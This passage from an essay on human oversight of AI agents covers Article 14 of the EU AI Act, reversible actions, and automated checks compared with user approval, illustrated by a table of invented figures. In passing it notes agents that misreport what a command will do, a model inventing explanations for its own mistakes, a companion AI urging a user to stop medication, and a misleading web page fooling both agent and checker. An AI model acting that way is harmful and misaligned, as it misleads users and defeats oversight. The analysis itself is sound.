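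Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using it is appropriate, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then win public approval.

Some researchers accept that overseers are unreliable but don't think this makes oversight hopeless. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that democracies don't expect their officials to be infallible, so they limit terms of office, have people decide jointly and require them to give reasons. Laux would apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An organisation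 can check for each of these. For example, a clerk with 30 seconds per case lacks access to the relevant information, however well trained they are.

Another reply is that Article 14 does not rely on the overseer alone, since it also requires companies to build suitable controls and displays into the system. When software identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the article requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. If each of them independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch 75%. They would probably catch fewer in practice, because both would be looking at the same resemblance that led to the software's error.

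These replies only partly answer Green's objection. Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch, so a company could provide clear instructions, a good display and a stop button, and still not know whether anyone would press the button in time. Testing overseers with planted errors, as Green's demand for evidence implies, would help the company find out.

### Needing less from the user

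Designers can make oversight depend less on users' beliefs about an AI, rather than trying to correct those beliefs. They can make actions reversible, state the consequences of each action plainly, and have software check actions automatically. This approach is especially useful if people's beliefs are inconsistent, because a backup works equally well whether the user currently thinks of the agent as a colleague or as a text generator.

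Making actions reversible gives people more time to notice mistakes. An email program that waits a minute before sending lets a user catch an error they missed when approving the message. But someone still has to notice the mistake in time, and people often miss errors that leave no visible trace. Backups also cost money, delays are annoying, and users may take more risks if they think they can undo anything.

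A plain statement of a command's consequences spares users from having to work them out. This could also help with privacy. Before saving a note to its memory, a chatbot could display the words "worried about a lump" with a warning that anyone using the account might see them mentioned later. Users could then refuse without understanding how the memory works. But these statements have to be right, and the agent may not be a reliable source for them, as Jason Lemkin found. Where possible, ordinary software should work out the consequences, for example by counting the records a command would delete.

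Automated checks don't get bored, and Anthropic argues for using them partly by citing the low refusal rate among its paid testers. But these checks may miss actions that a user doesn't want. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions over several years. Eighty are destructive commands, and 20 are messages that look harmless but that the user would not have wanted to send, such as one turning down a job interview. A user who has to approve every action pays little attention and stops 15% of each kind. The automated check stops 90% of the destructive commands and none of the messages. A user who has to approve only messages reads them more carefully and stops 60% of the unwanted ones.

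| Arrangement | Destructive commands stopped | Unwanted messages stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves everything | 12 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 15 |
| Automated check alone | 72 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 72 |
| Automated check, and user approves messages | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real choice. The automated check alone is far better than a tired user, but it lets every unwanted message through. It makes sense to save the user's attention for decisions that depend on what the user wants.

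Some losses from ending human review don't appear in such a table. People who stop reading code or commands may lose the ability to do it, and then can't take over when the automated check fails. If the checker is a language model similar to the agent, the same misleading web page might cause both to make mistakes. A company also learns from the actions its users refuse, and it will learn less if nobody refuses anything. And if no person approved a harmful action, it may be harder to decide who should be held responsible.

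Teaching users also has drawbacks. It takes time, and an update to the AI can make the lesson wrong. Drivers in the cruise control study forgot limitations they had read about but never encountered. Lessons that are too general may not help. For example, people who learned how a writing assistant worked left more mistakes in their letters. The advantage of teaching is that users can apply what they learn to other systems. Someone who knows that a language model may make up an explanation for its own mistake can use this knowledge with any chatbot, including one whose designers added no safeguards.

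Designers also can't make every decision for the user. Software can warn a woman that her chatbot will save a note about her illness, but she has to decide whether she would mind her husband reading it. Another user may be sure that his AI companion loves him, even as it advises him to stop his medication. An undo button won't help him because he doesn't want to undo anything. In such cases, somebody has to change what the user believes, and a five-minute video probably won't be enough.
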